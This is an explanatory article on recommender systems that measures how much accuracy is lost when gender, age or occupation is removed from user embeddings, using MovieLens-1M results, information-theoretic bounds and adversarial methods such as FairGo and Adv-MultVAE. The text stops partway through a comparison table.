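# Accuracy loss from removing sensitive information in recommender systems, and ways to recover it

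## What a recommender learns about its users, and what debiasing removes

A recommender system picks a few films, songs, products or job openings to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse. Most recommenders base their choices on what that person and other users clicked, rated, watched or bought. Because this behaviour also reflects who people are, a simple classifier can often predict a user's gender, age or occupation from the system's internal description of that user, even when the system's data doesn't include those traits.

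A *sensitive attribute* is a trait that someone has decided recommendations should not depend on. *Attribute removal* means changing the model until a classifier can no longer predict that trait from what the model has learned about a user. This usually makes recommendations less accurate, and a growing body of research measures that loss and looks for ways to undo it.

Researchers also call removal debiasing, erasure or attribute unlearning. "Debiasing" is the most ambiguous of these names. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) counted seven kinds of bias, including the bias that arises because people mostly rate what they like and the bias of algorithms towards popular items. Unfairness to groups of users is only one of the seven, so a paper on "debiased recommendation" may have nothing to do with gender or age.

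### From viewing history to scores

One way to recommend music is to have people describe it. Analysts for the internet radio service Pandora scored songs on hundreds of characteristics. Collaborative filtering instead relies only on patterns in users' behaviour. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the version that did best in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings.

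Picture a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, nearly all of it blank. Matrix factorisation gives every user a short list of numbers, the *user embedding*, and every film a list of the same length. To score a film for a user, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products (the dot product). Real systems of this type use perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic:

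| | War film (1.0, 0.2) | Romance (−0.9, 0.1) | Cartoon (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (−0.8, 0.5) | −0.70 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Ben (0.9, 0.4) | 0.98 | −0.77 | 0.45 |

Ana's score for the romance is (−0.8 × −0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.77, the highest in her row, so the romance goes to the top of her list. Ben's top recommendation is the war film.

Training sets these numbers by comparing each known rating with the predicted one and slightly adjusting both lists to shrink the error, with a penalty that keeps the numbers from growing large. A person might afterwards label the first number "war film versus romance", but nobody chooses that meaning in advance, and many learned dimensions have no obvious label.

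The full model also includes an offset for each film and each user. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above that, and a critical user called Joe rates films 0.3 below it. This gives a prediction of 3.9 stars before the dot product of the embeddings is added. Joe's offset shifts all of his predictions equally, so the order of his list depends only on the films' offsets and the dot products.

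Later models replace the table of embeddings with neural networks. In MultVAE, one network turns a user's whole history into an embedding, and a second turns the embedding into a score for every film. Several removal studies use MultVAE as their *backbone*, the recommender to which they add a removal method. In a recommender built on a language model, a hidden vector serves as the embedding.

### Why deleting the gender column does not help

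Ana's first number is negative because of the films she watched. If women in the data watched romances more often than men did, more women than men will have a negative first number, so the number is evidence about gender even though no one entered a gender.

Koren and colleagues found something close to this in the Netflix data. The first dimension that factorisation extracted from the ratings ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads, such as *Moonstruck*.

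In the fairness literature, leaving the attribute out of the data is called "fairness through unawareness". According to Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, researchers widely disregard this approach because the remaining data still hold the same information indirectly. It is even weaker for collaborative filtering, where there is often no gender column to delete. As Yao and Huang (2017) point out in *Beyond Parity*, these methods infer hidden traits from behaviour rather than working from measured features.

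Testing this requires viewing histories from people whose demographics are known, and few public datasets have both. Much of the evidence on attribute removal therefore comes from one of them, the *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003), released by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. It holds 1,000,209 ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people who joined the MovieLens website in 2000. Each person rated at least 20 films from one to five whole stars, but about 96% of the possible ratings are missing. Each user record lists a gender (M or F), one of seven age bands and one of 21 occupation codes. Users volunteered these details, GroupLens did not check them, and the dataset excludes anyone who provided none. The sample is old and self-selected, but researchers still rely on it. For example, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) uses it with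 gender, age and occupation as the sensitive attributes.

### Measuring leakage with a probe

A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train, after the recommender is finished, to predict users' gender from their embeddings. They freeze the recommender, fit the probe on some of the users whose gender they know, and test it on the rest. *Leakage* is how much better than chance the probe does.

Plain accuracy is a poor score for a probe. MovieLens-1M has 4,331 men and 1,709 women, so labelling everyone a man is right 72% of the time without using any information about individual users. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of men and the share of women that the probe labels correctly. Labelling everyone a man gets all of the men and none of the women right, which gives a score of 0.5. A probe that correctly labels 80% of the men and 60% of the women scores 0.7.

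Whether a recommender appears to have learned its users' gender can depend on which accuracy measure is used. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) trained MultVAE on MovieLens-1M without giving it anyone's gender, froze it and fitted a probe to predict gender. The probe's accuracy was 0.692, slightly worse than labelling everyone a man, but its balanced accuracy was 0.707, far above the 0.5 expected by chance. On a music-listening dataset, the balanced accuracy was 0.717.

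They had also discarded the star ratings and kept only which films each person had rated, so the gender signal in that experiment came entirely from the choice of films. The ratings themselves also carry information about gender. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) found that they closely match common stereotypes about which films men and women prefer. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, treat the ratings and the choice of films as partly overlapping signals, and give each user a separate embedding for each. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) computed MovieLens-1M embeddings from ratings alone and found dimensions associated with age as well as gender, specifically with being 18 to 24 and with being female.

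The other common score is *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives each user a number for how likely that user is to be a woman, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman has a higher number than a randomly chosen man. Chance is again 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. AUC and balanced accuracy measure different quantities, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful.

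With more than two categories, chance-level balanced accuracy is one divided by the number of categories, as *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) notes. It is 0.14 for the seven age bands of MovieLens-1M and 0.05 for the 21 occupations. Researchers often merge categories, which changes the baseline. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* reduces the 21 occupations to "working" and "non-working", which would put chance at 0.5. A leakage figure for "occupation" therefore means little without the number of categories. Some studies treat age as a number and report the probe's average error in years. A larger error then means less leakage, and the sensible baseline is the error from guessing the same typical age for everyone.

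Recommendations themselves can also leak information about users. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, inferred users' traits from the lists that a recommender showed them. Outsiders can see such lists when, for instance, users share them on social media. To get more information from a short list, they added similar items to it before passing it to a classifier. They report inference accuracies of up to 0.764, which is hard to judge without knowing what share of the users belonged to the largest group.

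### Measuring accuracy

To test recommendations without showing them to anyone, researchers hide part of each test user's history and check whether the recommender suggests the hidden items. For example, Ganhör and colleagues gave the recommender 80% of each test user's films and hid the other 20%.

Suppose the hidden films are *Fargo*, *Alien* and *Big*, and the recommender's top five are:

1. *Jaws*
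2. *Fargo*
3. *Heat*
4. *Alien*
5. *Babe*

**Hit@5** measures only whether the top five contain at least one hidden film. They do, so this user scores 1. The average over all users is the share whose top five contain at least one hidden film.

**Recall@5** is the fraction of the hidden films that appear in the top five, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Some studies hide only one film per user, which makes Hit@k and Recall@k equal.

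**NDCG@5**, normalised discounted cumulative gain, is also higher when the right films are nearer the top. A correct film at rank *r* scores 1/log₂(*r* + 1), so *Fargo* at rank 2 scores 0.63 and *Alien* at rank 4 scores 0.43, for a total of 1.06. The best possible list would have all three hidden films in the first three places and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. NDCG@5 is the ratio of the two totals, 1.06/2.13 = 0.50. If *Fargo* and *Alien* moved up to ranks 1 and 2, NDCG@5 would rise to 0.77, while Hit@5 and Recall@5 would not change. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) explains that the discount represents a guess about how far down a list people look.

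**RMSE**, root mean squared error, suits systems that predict star ratings. It is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better. Predictions of 4.2, 3.0 and 2.5 against true ratings of 5, 3 and 2 give an RMSE of 0.54 stars.

A loss on any of these scores should be reported with the starting score. In Ganhör and colleagues' experiments, the unmodified MultVAE reached an NDCG@10 of 0.621 on MovieLens-1M and 0.211 on the music data. A loss of 0.02 would be about 3% of the MovieLens-1M score and more than 9% of the music score.

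### Three aims that all go by the name of fairness

Attribute removal serves the idea of fairness that recommendations should not depend on the attribute. The statistical form of this idea is *demographic parity*, which requires predicted scores to have the same distribution for women as for men. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) distinguishes it from a weaker condition, under which gender makes no difference once everything else about the user is fixed. Deleting the gender column can achieve the weaker condition because it removes gender's direct influence, but gender still has an indirect influence through viewing history. Full independence requires removing both.

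Studies often test a weaker condition than full independence. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) measures the gap between two groups' average predicted ratings. That gap can be zero even if every man gets war films and every woman gets romances. A stricter test compares the groups item by item.

*Counterfactual fairness* means that each user's recommendations would have been the same had the user's gender been different. Testing for it requires a causal model of how gender affects what people watch, because the user's viewing history might also have been different.

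Removal methods work on the embedding. Some train the recommender against a classifier that tries to predict the attribute (adversarial removal), and others use a linear map to delete directions from the embedding (projection). The reasoning is that if an embedding holds no information about gender, neither do scores computed from that embedding alone. But a system can equalise its outputs across genders while gender remains easy to predict from the embedding. Vassøy and Langseth therefore treat neutral embeddings as a separate category, closely related to parity of outputs.

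A different aim is to give each group equally good recommendations. Women and men may receive entirely different films, so long as the films suit both about equally well. To check this, one can compute a metric such as NDCG for each group and compare the results. Ekstrand and colleagues describe an earlier study that did this on MovieLens-1M and on music data and found significant differences between genders, and in some cases between age groups. They also warn against closing such a gap by making the better-served group's results worse, since giving one user good recommendations doesn't prevent another from getting them.

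Fair exposure concerns whether items and the people who make or sell them, such as new musicians or small sellers, get a reasonable share of the places near the top of lists. Only one item can be first in a list, so these places are scarce.

A recommender can easily meet one of these aims without meeting the others. If it shows everyone the same bestsellers, its recommendations are independent of gender, but they may suit men much better than women, and unknown authors get no exposure.

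Anti-discrimination law may require independence, or users may ask for it. Ganhör and colleagues add privacy and the concern that recommendations isolate demographic groups in separate bubbles. The case for independence is clearest with jobs. Ekstrand and colleagues cite research on Facebook showing that an advertiser who wanted people of all genders to see a job advertisement could still reach a skewed audience, because the platform optimised for relevance. A recommender that shows science toys to boys but not to girls raises a similar objection, even if boys have clicked on them more in the past.

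Yao and Huang argue that demographic parity is appropriate only when preferences have nothing to do with the attribute. Tastes do vary with gender and age, so enforcing parity can seriously damage recommendations. They proposed comparing prediction errors between groups instead. By this standard, a course recommender is unfair if it overestimates men's interest in science courses and underestimates women's. In simulations, they made the training data increasingly unrepresentative by skewing who was in it and which courses each group had rated. All four of their error-based measures worsened in step with the recommender's overall error, but the parity measure did not. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* that when a language-model recommender's list changes with the user's stated gender, the change may reflect a real difference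 in preference.

The strength of this objection depends on what the system recommends. Job seekers' past behaviour partly reflects the opportunities they had, so a recommender that reproduces it faithfully may do harm. Differences in film choices mostly reflect taste, so the argument for independence is probably weakest for film ratings, which are the standard test data for attribute removal.

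## Why removing an attribute costs accuracy

Ana's first number, −0.8, puts the romance at the top of her list and is also evidence that she is a woman. Suppose a method hides gender by setting everyone's first number to zero. Ana's scores become 0.10 for the war film, 0.05 for the romance and 0.45 for the cartoon, and Ben's become 0.08, 0.04 and 0.36. Both now get the cartoon first, the war film second and the romance last. The recommender can no longer distinguish a romance fan from a war-film fan, because the first number held information about both gender and taste.

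Real embeddings have more dimensions and mix these signals in messier ways, but the loss has the same cause. Part of it is unavoidable for any method that removes the attribute completely, because the attribute is linked to taste. The rest comes from methods that delete more than they need to.

### What gender and taste have in common

*Mutual information* measures how much learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men like a film, half of the 200 people like it, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a random person in the group does. Learning the person's gender changes the chance from 50% to 60% for a woman or 40% for a man, and either way 0.97 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information between gender and liking the film is the difference, about 0.03 bits.

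An embedding usually reveals far more than that about whether someone will like a film. *Partial information decomposition* separates the overlapping part from the rest by splitting the information that two sources give about a third thing into what both supply, what only one supplies, and what emerges only from combining them. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) gives examples in which zip code and county may provide the same information about race, while shopping preferences may reveal something about gender that an address does not. In a recommender, the two sources are the embedding and the user's gender, and the third thing is taste. Ana's liking for cartoons is in the embedding only, since nobody could infer it from her gender.

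Removing gender completely means losing at least the information that both sources supply. When several attributes must be removed, this includes whatever any of them reveals. The *unavoidable loss* is what even the best possible method would lose. The *avoidable loss* is any additional loss from the method actually used, and only this portion can be recovered without reintroducing leakage.

The unavoidable loss can be much larger than the 0.03 bits that gender and taste share. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated it for a yes-or-no taste and an attribute with two values, assuming that the data determine both perfectly. The most information about taste that can survive is

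H(Y) − Δ × H(A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about taste, H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute, and Δ is the difference between the two groups' rates of liking the film. In the example this is 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 bits, so the loss is 0.2 bits. To see why, sort the 200 people into three new embeddings:

| New embedding | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 who like the film | 40 who like it |
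| Second | 40 who don't | 40 who don't |
| Third | 20 who like it | 20 who don't |

Every embedding has as many women as men, so none of them reveals gender. The first two still reveal taste exactly. The third doesn't, because all the men who like the film are already in the first two, so the 20 remaining women who like it have to share an embedding with 20 men who don't. For those 40 people, a fifth of the total, the embedding leaves a 50% chance that any one of them likes the film. The average loss across everyone is 0.2 bits of information about taste.

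If the embedding contained no information about this film except through gender, deleting gender would lose only the 0.03 bits. Real recommenders fall between these two cases, so the unavoidable loss depends on both how well the recommender captured individual tastes and how much the groups differ.

Zhao and colleagues also consider numerical quantities such as star ratings. For these, removing the attribute makes at least a fraction ρ² of the variance unpredictable, where ρ is the correlation between the attribute and the rating. If a film's ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with age, removing age makes at least 4% of their variance unpredictable.

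### A lower bound on the error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a related limit on error rates. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who like the film. If a yes-or-no predictor satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

The proof takes a few lines. Under demographic parity, the predictor answers "like" for the same fraction *r* of women and of men. Since 60% of the women like the film, a predictor that answers "like" for only 50% of them must be wrong about at least 10% of them, however well it chooses the 50%. In general, the women's error rate is at least the distance from 0.6 to *r*, and the men's is at least the distance from *r* to 0.4. Going from 0.6 to 0.4 by way of *r* cannot be shorter than going directly, so

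women's error rate + men's error rate ≥ |0.6 − *r*| + |*r* − 0.4| ≥ 0.2.

The three embeddings in the table reach this bound. Predicting "like" for the first and third is correct for all women and wrong for 20% of men.

The bound does not determine which group the errors fall on. About 28% of MovieLens-1M users are women. If the predictor predicts "like" for 40% of each group, all the unavoidable errors fall on women and affect 20% of them, but under 6% of all users. If it predicts "like" for 60% of each group, the errors fall on men and affect about 14% of all users. A method that minimises overall error subject to parity will therefore tend to put the errors on the smaller group.

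Partial parity lowers the bound. If the predictor predicts "like" for 55% of women and 45% of men, the remaining gap of 0.1 is subtracted from the 0.2, so the error rates must add up to at least 0.1. Zhao and Gordon prove a similar bound for embeddings, which shrinks as the women's and men's embeddings become easier to tell apart. Practical methods may leave much of the information about the attribute in the embeddings. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues prove in *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) that a network without randomness whose layers are all one-to-one functions keeps all the information about the attribute, even if it is harder for a probe to extract.

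### Why the bound rarely matters for recommenders

The inequality sets a lower bound on the errors. It doesn't determine how much they must rise when a method removes an attribute, because a predictor that already makes many errors may meet the bound before the removal.

This happened in Zhao and Gordon's own experiment, which predicted from US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the bound was 0.197. They then trained the network against a classifier that tried to predict gender, giving that classifier more and more weight:

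| Weight on hiding gender | Sum of the two error rates | Remaining parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Even the unmodified predictor's errors were well above the bound. Raising the weight to 5 closed most of the parity gap and added only 0.020 to the errors. Raising it from 5 to 50 closed another 0.004 of the gap and added another 0.065 to the errors. The bound cannot account for that last increase, and most of it looks avoidable.

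Recommenders are even further from the bound. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) hid one film per MovieLens-1M user and had three ordinary recommendation models rank it against the whole catalogue. The hidden film reached the top ten for only 10 to 11% of users. Since these models already miss for about nine users in ten, the requirement that two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.2 barely constrains them.

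The theorem also doesn't directly fit recommenders, because it is about a yes-or-no decision on one film, while a recommender produces a ranked list. About 96% of the MovieLens-1M table is blank, so a predictor that always predicts "won't watch" is right nearly all the time and satisfies parity perfectly, but it can't rank films.

A recommendation list can also serve more than one taste. Suppose every woman next watches the same romance and every man next watches the same war film. The base rates differ by 1, the largest possible gap. A recommender that must treat everyone alike and shows only one film fails one group completely. If it shows both films to everyone, Hit@2 is perfect, but NDCG@2 falls because one group finds its film in second place and scores 0.63 instead of 1. The accuracy lost by removing an attribute therefore depends on the length of the list and on the metric, and the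 theorem doesn't give a figure for either.

### How much of an embedding can survive

The limits so far concern one known target, such as whether a user likes a particular film. But the same embedding is used for thousands of films, so it also matters how much information about the original embedding can be kept overall. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if the new embedding contains no information about the attribute, it can keep at most H(X|A) bits about the original, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about a user's original embedding X that remains once the attribute A is known.

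The argument is that information about the original embedding consists of which group the user belongs to and where the user sits within that group. Perfect erasure removes all the group information, so what remains cannot exceed the variety within the groups.

A recommender might have four equally common user embeddings, one each for women who like cartoons, women who don't, men who like cartoons and men who don't. Identifying one of the four takes 2 bits, and gender accounts for 1 of them, so removing gender leaves at most 1 bit. Merging the two embeddings for cartoon fans, and the two for everyone else, keeps that full bit.

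The result assumes a finite number of possible embeddings, more embeddings than groups, and no embedding that occurs in both groups. The last condition is strong because it means that the original embedding identifies gender with certainty, whereas the probes on MovieLens-1M reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. A fixed rule that turns each old embedding into one new embedding can reach the limit only if the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, with the same number of embeddings occurring at the same frequencies. MovieLens-1M does not meet this condition because it has far more men than women, each with their own embedding.

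For unequal groups, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proposes a method that assigns some of the new embeddings at random. On synthetic data, the method erased the attribute completely but kept less information than the limit allows. Linear methods kept a lot of information on the same data but leaked the attribute. Two earlier nonlinear methods hid it but lost much of the other information.

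The bigger problem for recommendation is that a method can reach the theoretical limit and still ruin the recommendations, because the information it keeps about the original embedding may not be about taste. In the example with four embeddings, one could merge the women who like cartoons with the men who don't, and the women who don't with the men who do. This also hides gender perfectly and keeps 1 bit about the original embedding, but the new embedding would reveal nothing about whether someone likes cartoons.

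### Where avoidable loss comes from

One source of accuracy loss is the probe, a classifier that many removal methods train to find the attribute. These methods then delete or suppress whatever the probe used. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use features of the main task even when the attribute's own features would give it perfect accuracy, because combining the two can separate the groups by a wider margin. If a gender probe gave some weight to Ana's second number as well as her first, deleting the probe's direction would also damage the information about her liking for cartoons. Repeating the deletion can eventually wipe out the whole embedding.

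Kumar and colleagues use a slightly different standard from recommender researchers who remove attributes. They count it as damage whenever a method deletes a task feature that merely correlates with the attribute. Some of this damage is unavoidable if the goal is that no probe can predict gender, because any feature that correlates with gender then has to change. But their proof needs the correlation to hold only for the few examples that are hardest to classify, and in such cases a method can remove far more information than independence from the attribute requires.

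A projection can reduce accuracy by deleting certain directions and by rearranging what remains. Projections that delete the same directions can rearrange the rest differently. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that refitting a linear predictor after the projection, with no penalty on the size of its weights, gives predictions that depend only on which directions were deleted. This removes any extra loss from a bad rearrangement. The rearrangement still matters if a recommender keeps its old film vectors, or refits them with a penalty as matrix factorisation does.

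Zhao and colleagues offer a test for avoidable loss in real recommenders. It adds two fractions: the remaining leakage divided by the mutual information between attribute and taste, and the taste information lost divided by the unavoidable loss. If the total exceeds 1, a better embedding exists. In the example of 200 people, an embedding that leaks half of the 0.03 bits and has lost 0.15 of the 0.2 bits scores 1.25. Using the gender-free embedding for a random half of the people and exact knowledge of their taste for the other half would leak the same amount but lose only 0.10 bits. However, the test assumes that the data determine taste perfectly. Most of the taste information missing from a real recommender was never in its data, and the test would count all of it as lost.

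Comparing methods with each other is more practical. Feng and colleagues tested four methods on four datasets with three backbone models. One added random noise to the embeddings, one adjusted them after training, and one used adversarial training. The fourth, their own method RAID, pulled the embeddings of different groups towards a common distribution during training.

| Method | Average loss of NDCG | Average fall in the probe's balanced accuracy |
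|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 59% | 19% |
| Adjustment after training | 9% | 22% |
| Adversarial training | 15% | 13% |
| RAID | 6% | 29% |

The method that removed the most information about the attribute lost the least accuracy. If all of these losses were unavoidable, it should have lost the most, so the other three methods must have lost some accuracy unnecessarily.

With a neural backbone on MovieLens-1M, random noise cut NDCG@10 from 0.054 to 0.007 but barely reduced the probe's balanced accuracy for gender, from 0.749 to 0.734. In one music dataset, the probe scored 0.336 for age before any removal, barely above the chance level of 0.333 for three age groups. On that backbone, adversarial training still reduced NDCG@10 from 0.018 to 0.014, and RAID reduced it to 0.015. On this evidence, nearly all of that loss was avoidable, though a stronger probe might have found more to remove.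 RAID was not always the best method. For gender on MovieLens-1M with another backbone, RAID and the adjustment after training both brought the probe down to about chance, but RAID reduced NDCG@10 from 0.052 to 0.046, while the adjustment reduced it only to 0.051.

Some losses that are unavoidable with the available data could be avoided with better data. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes two limits on the trade-off. One depends on the link between the target and the sensitive attribute. The other is stricter and depends on how much information the available data contain about the target. Results between the two limits require better data. In the paper's tests on photographs of faces, a few models trained on larger outside datasets passed the stricter limit. By analogy, a recommender that loses a clue to taste when gender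 information is removed might recover it from another source, such as a user's stated favourite genres, if that source doesn't also reveal gender.

### When removal costs nothing, or helps

If taste and the attribute are independent, Δ, ρ and the unavoidable loss are all zero. Dehdashtian and colleagues found a case close to this in FairFace, a set of face photographs, where the task was to predict a person's sex and the sensitive attribute was race. They concluded that there was no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Three existing methods still did worse than the estimated limit on both measures. Their accuracies were 91 to 93%, compared with a limit of 94%, and their parity gaps were about 6 points, compared with 3. The estimated limit is somewhat optimistic because it was calculated from all the images, with none held out for testing.

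Removing an attribute also loses no accuracy if the attribute is encoded only in directions that don't affect the scores. If every film's first number had been zero, deleting Ana's first number would not have changed her scores.

Feng and colleagues report a few results in which removing an attribute did not appear to reduce recommendation accuracy. On Last.fm-360K, a music dataset, RAID lowered the probe's balanced accuracy for gender from 0.712 to 0.486 with one backbone, while NDCG@10 stayed at 0.053. They rounded to the nearest 0.001, which could hide a loss of up to about 2%. On data from a short-video app, NDCG@10 rose from 0.015 to 0.016 after removal of one user attribute, but a change of one in the last digit is too small to count as a gain.

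Removing an attribute can improve accuracy when its link to taste is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but not afterwards. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a language model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, where sentences with negation words happen to be contradictions more often. They prove that a classifier may rely on such a signal even when genuine features would classify every training example correctly. Once the correlation changes, the classifier would be more accurate without the signal.

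Something similar could happen in a shop that once advertised science toys only to boys. A recommender trained on those sales would learn that girls don't want them, and removing gender could improve its recommendations after the campaign ended. Measured on sales from the campaign, however, accuracy would still fall. Removal might also help when a pattern is accidental. Many films in MovieLens-1M have few ratings from women, so a model may learn gender differences that are only noise. But whether removal helps in practice depends on the method. When Kumar and colleagues applied repeated projection to a classifier that didn't use the unwanted signal, it either began to use the signal or became less accurate.

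A weaker independence requirement can also reduce the accuracy loss. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows that the bound on error rates vanishes if the embedding has to be independent of gender only among people with the same taste.

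## Removing one attribute by adversarial training

Adversarial removal hides a sensitive attribute during the recommender's training. Engineers train a classifier to predict the attribute from the user embedding, and they train the recommender to make that classifier less accurate.

### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The recommender computes a user's embedding and scores items with it.
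2. The classifier predicts the user's gender from the same embedding.
3. Training adjusts the classifier to predict gender better.
4. Training adjusts the recommender to recommend better and to make the classifier's prediction worse.

A *gradient* gives the direction in which a change to the embedding would raise an error fastest. Training normally moves the other way. To make the classifier worse, engineers reverse the sign of its gradient before it reaches the recommender, and multiply it by a chosen weight, λ (lambda). The recommender's combined loss is

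L = L_rec − λ × L_attr,

where L_rec is the recommendation error and L_attr is the classifier's error. The recommender minimises L, while the classifier minimises L_attr alone.

Ana's embedding, for example, is (−0.8, 0.5). If the classifier multiplies her first number by −2 and ignores the second, it gets 1.6, which a logistic function turns into a probability of 0.832 that she is a woman. The gradient of the classifier's error with respect to her first number is then (0.832 − 1) × (−2) = 0.336. If she has just watched the romance, the gradient of the recommendation error, calculated the same way, is 0.285.

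Both gradients are positive, so making her first number more negative would reduce both errors. The number would describe her taste better but also make her gender easier to predict. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is 0.285 − 0.168 = 0.117, so training makes the number more negative and leakage grows. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.285 − 0.336 = −0.051, so training moves the number towards zero. Only the recommendation error affects her second number, which represents her liking for cartoons.

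### What lambda controls

At λ = 0 the recommender trains as usual, and a higher λ gives more weight to hiding the attribute. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* that, with the best possible classifier, λ limits how much uncertainty about ratings training can add for each bit of uncertainty it adds about the attribute. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 bits.

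Each λ requires its own training run, which gives one pair of values for accuracy and leakage. In theory, the pairs form a smooth curve along which lower leakage comes with lower accuracy. Real curves are rougher, as the first experiment on recommenders showed.

In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) borrowed gradient reversal from work on models that must not reveal which dataset an example came from. They applied it to MovieLens-1M with Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a method that learns embeddings by ranking watched films above unwatched ones. They hid gender and age, grouped into seven bands, at the same time. They held out the last film each user watched and tried embeddings of 10, 20 and 50 numbers.

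| λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy for gender, 10 numbers | 77.0% | 74.2% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Hit@10, 10 numbers | 3.05% | 2.76% | 2.88% | 2.43% | 2.67% |
| Probe's accuracy for gender, 50 numbers | 77.8% | 74.3% | 72.2% | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Hit@10, 50 numbers | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.22% | 2.22% | 2.15% |

With 10 numbers and λ = 0.1, the probe did no better than labelling everyone a man, which is correct for 71.7% of users. Hit@10 fell from 3.05% to 2.88%, a relative loss of 5.6%. That drop amounts to about ten users out of 6,040, and Hit@10 was lower at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 0.1, so chance probably explains part of the pattern.

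The leakage figures may also be too low. Resheff and colleagues tested the 10-number embeddings from λ = 1 with several other kinds of classifier, and none clearly beat the 71.7% baseline. But they measured plain accuracy, which can miss leakage, as it did for the unmodified MultVAE.

### A theory of the trade-off

Resheff and colleagues also tried to prove that good recommendations must reveal sensitive information. In the earlier example, 60% of women and 40% of men like a film, so gender supplies 0.03 of the 1 bit needed to know whether a random person likes it. The information from gender and the information from a prediction independent of gender cannot add up to more than 1 bit. A prediction that supplies more than 0.97 bits must therefore reveal something about gender. The embedding must reveal at least as much, because the prediction is computed from it.

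The theorem doesn't support their conclusion that any meaningful recommender leaks any user characteristic, because it applies only above the threshold, and no real recommender comes near 97% of the available information about a film like this. Zhao and colleagues' limit for the same film, 0.8 bits, is tighter, but real recommenders still fall far short of it. Real recommenders do leak gender, but the evidence comes from probes.

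### FairGo and Adv-MultVAE

In FairGo, Wu and colleagues leave the trained recommender unchanged and pass its embeddings through a second network, the filter, which they train against the classifier. FairGo also addresses a leak that the earlier method didn't. Even if Ana's own embedding doesn't reveal the sensitive attribute, the films she rated may still reveal it, because their average vector leans towards romance.

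Wu and colleagues tried to predict gender on MovieLens-1M from a user's neighborhood in the graph linking users to the films they rated. With a graph-based backbone, the AUC was 0.704 from the user's own embedding and 0.680 from the films the user had rated. It fell to 0.581 two steps from the user and to 0.513, close to chance, at three steps. Because gender can also be predicted from the rated films, FairGo trains its classifier on both the user's filtered embedding and a rating-weighted average of the filtered film embeddings.

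In their tests, FairGo was somewhat more accurate and leaked less about the attribute than a method by Bose and Hamilton that hides the attribute only in each user's own embedding. With the graph backbone, FairGo had an RMSE of 0.907 and an AUC of 0.504, compared with 0.920 and 0.518 for the other method. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the neighbourhood step may not explain the whole difference.

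Adv-MultVAE, by Ganhör and colleagues, adds the classifier to MultVAE. *LEGO* (2025) calls it the first work on this problem in recommenders, though Resheff and colleagues published theirs four years before Adv-MultVAE. Ganhör and colleagues balanced the genders in the training data by repeating women's histories, then tested the model on users left out of training.

The table gives the results for gender. For Resheff and colleagues it uses the setting with 10 numbers and λ = 0.1.

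| Method and backbone | Data | Accuracy, before → after | Leakage, before → after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resheff and colleagues, ranking model | MovieLens-1M | Hit@10: 3.05% → 2.88% | Plain accuracy: 77.0% → 71.3% | 5.6% |
| FairGo, matrix factorisation | MovieLens-1M | RMSE: 0.868 → 0.915 | AUC: 0.662 → 0.504 | 5.4% |
| FairGo, graph model | MovieLens-1M | RMSE: 0.856 → 0.907 | AUC: 0.704 → 0.504 | 5.9% |
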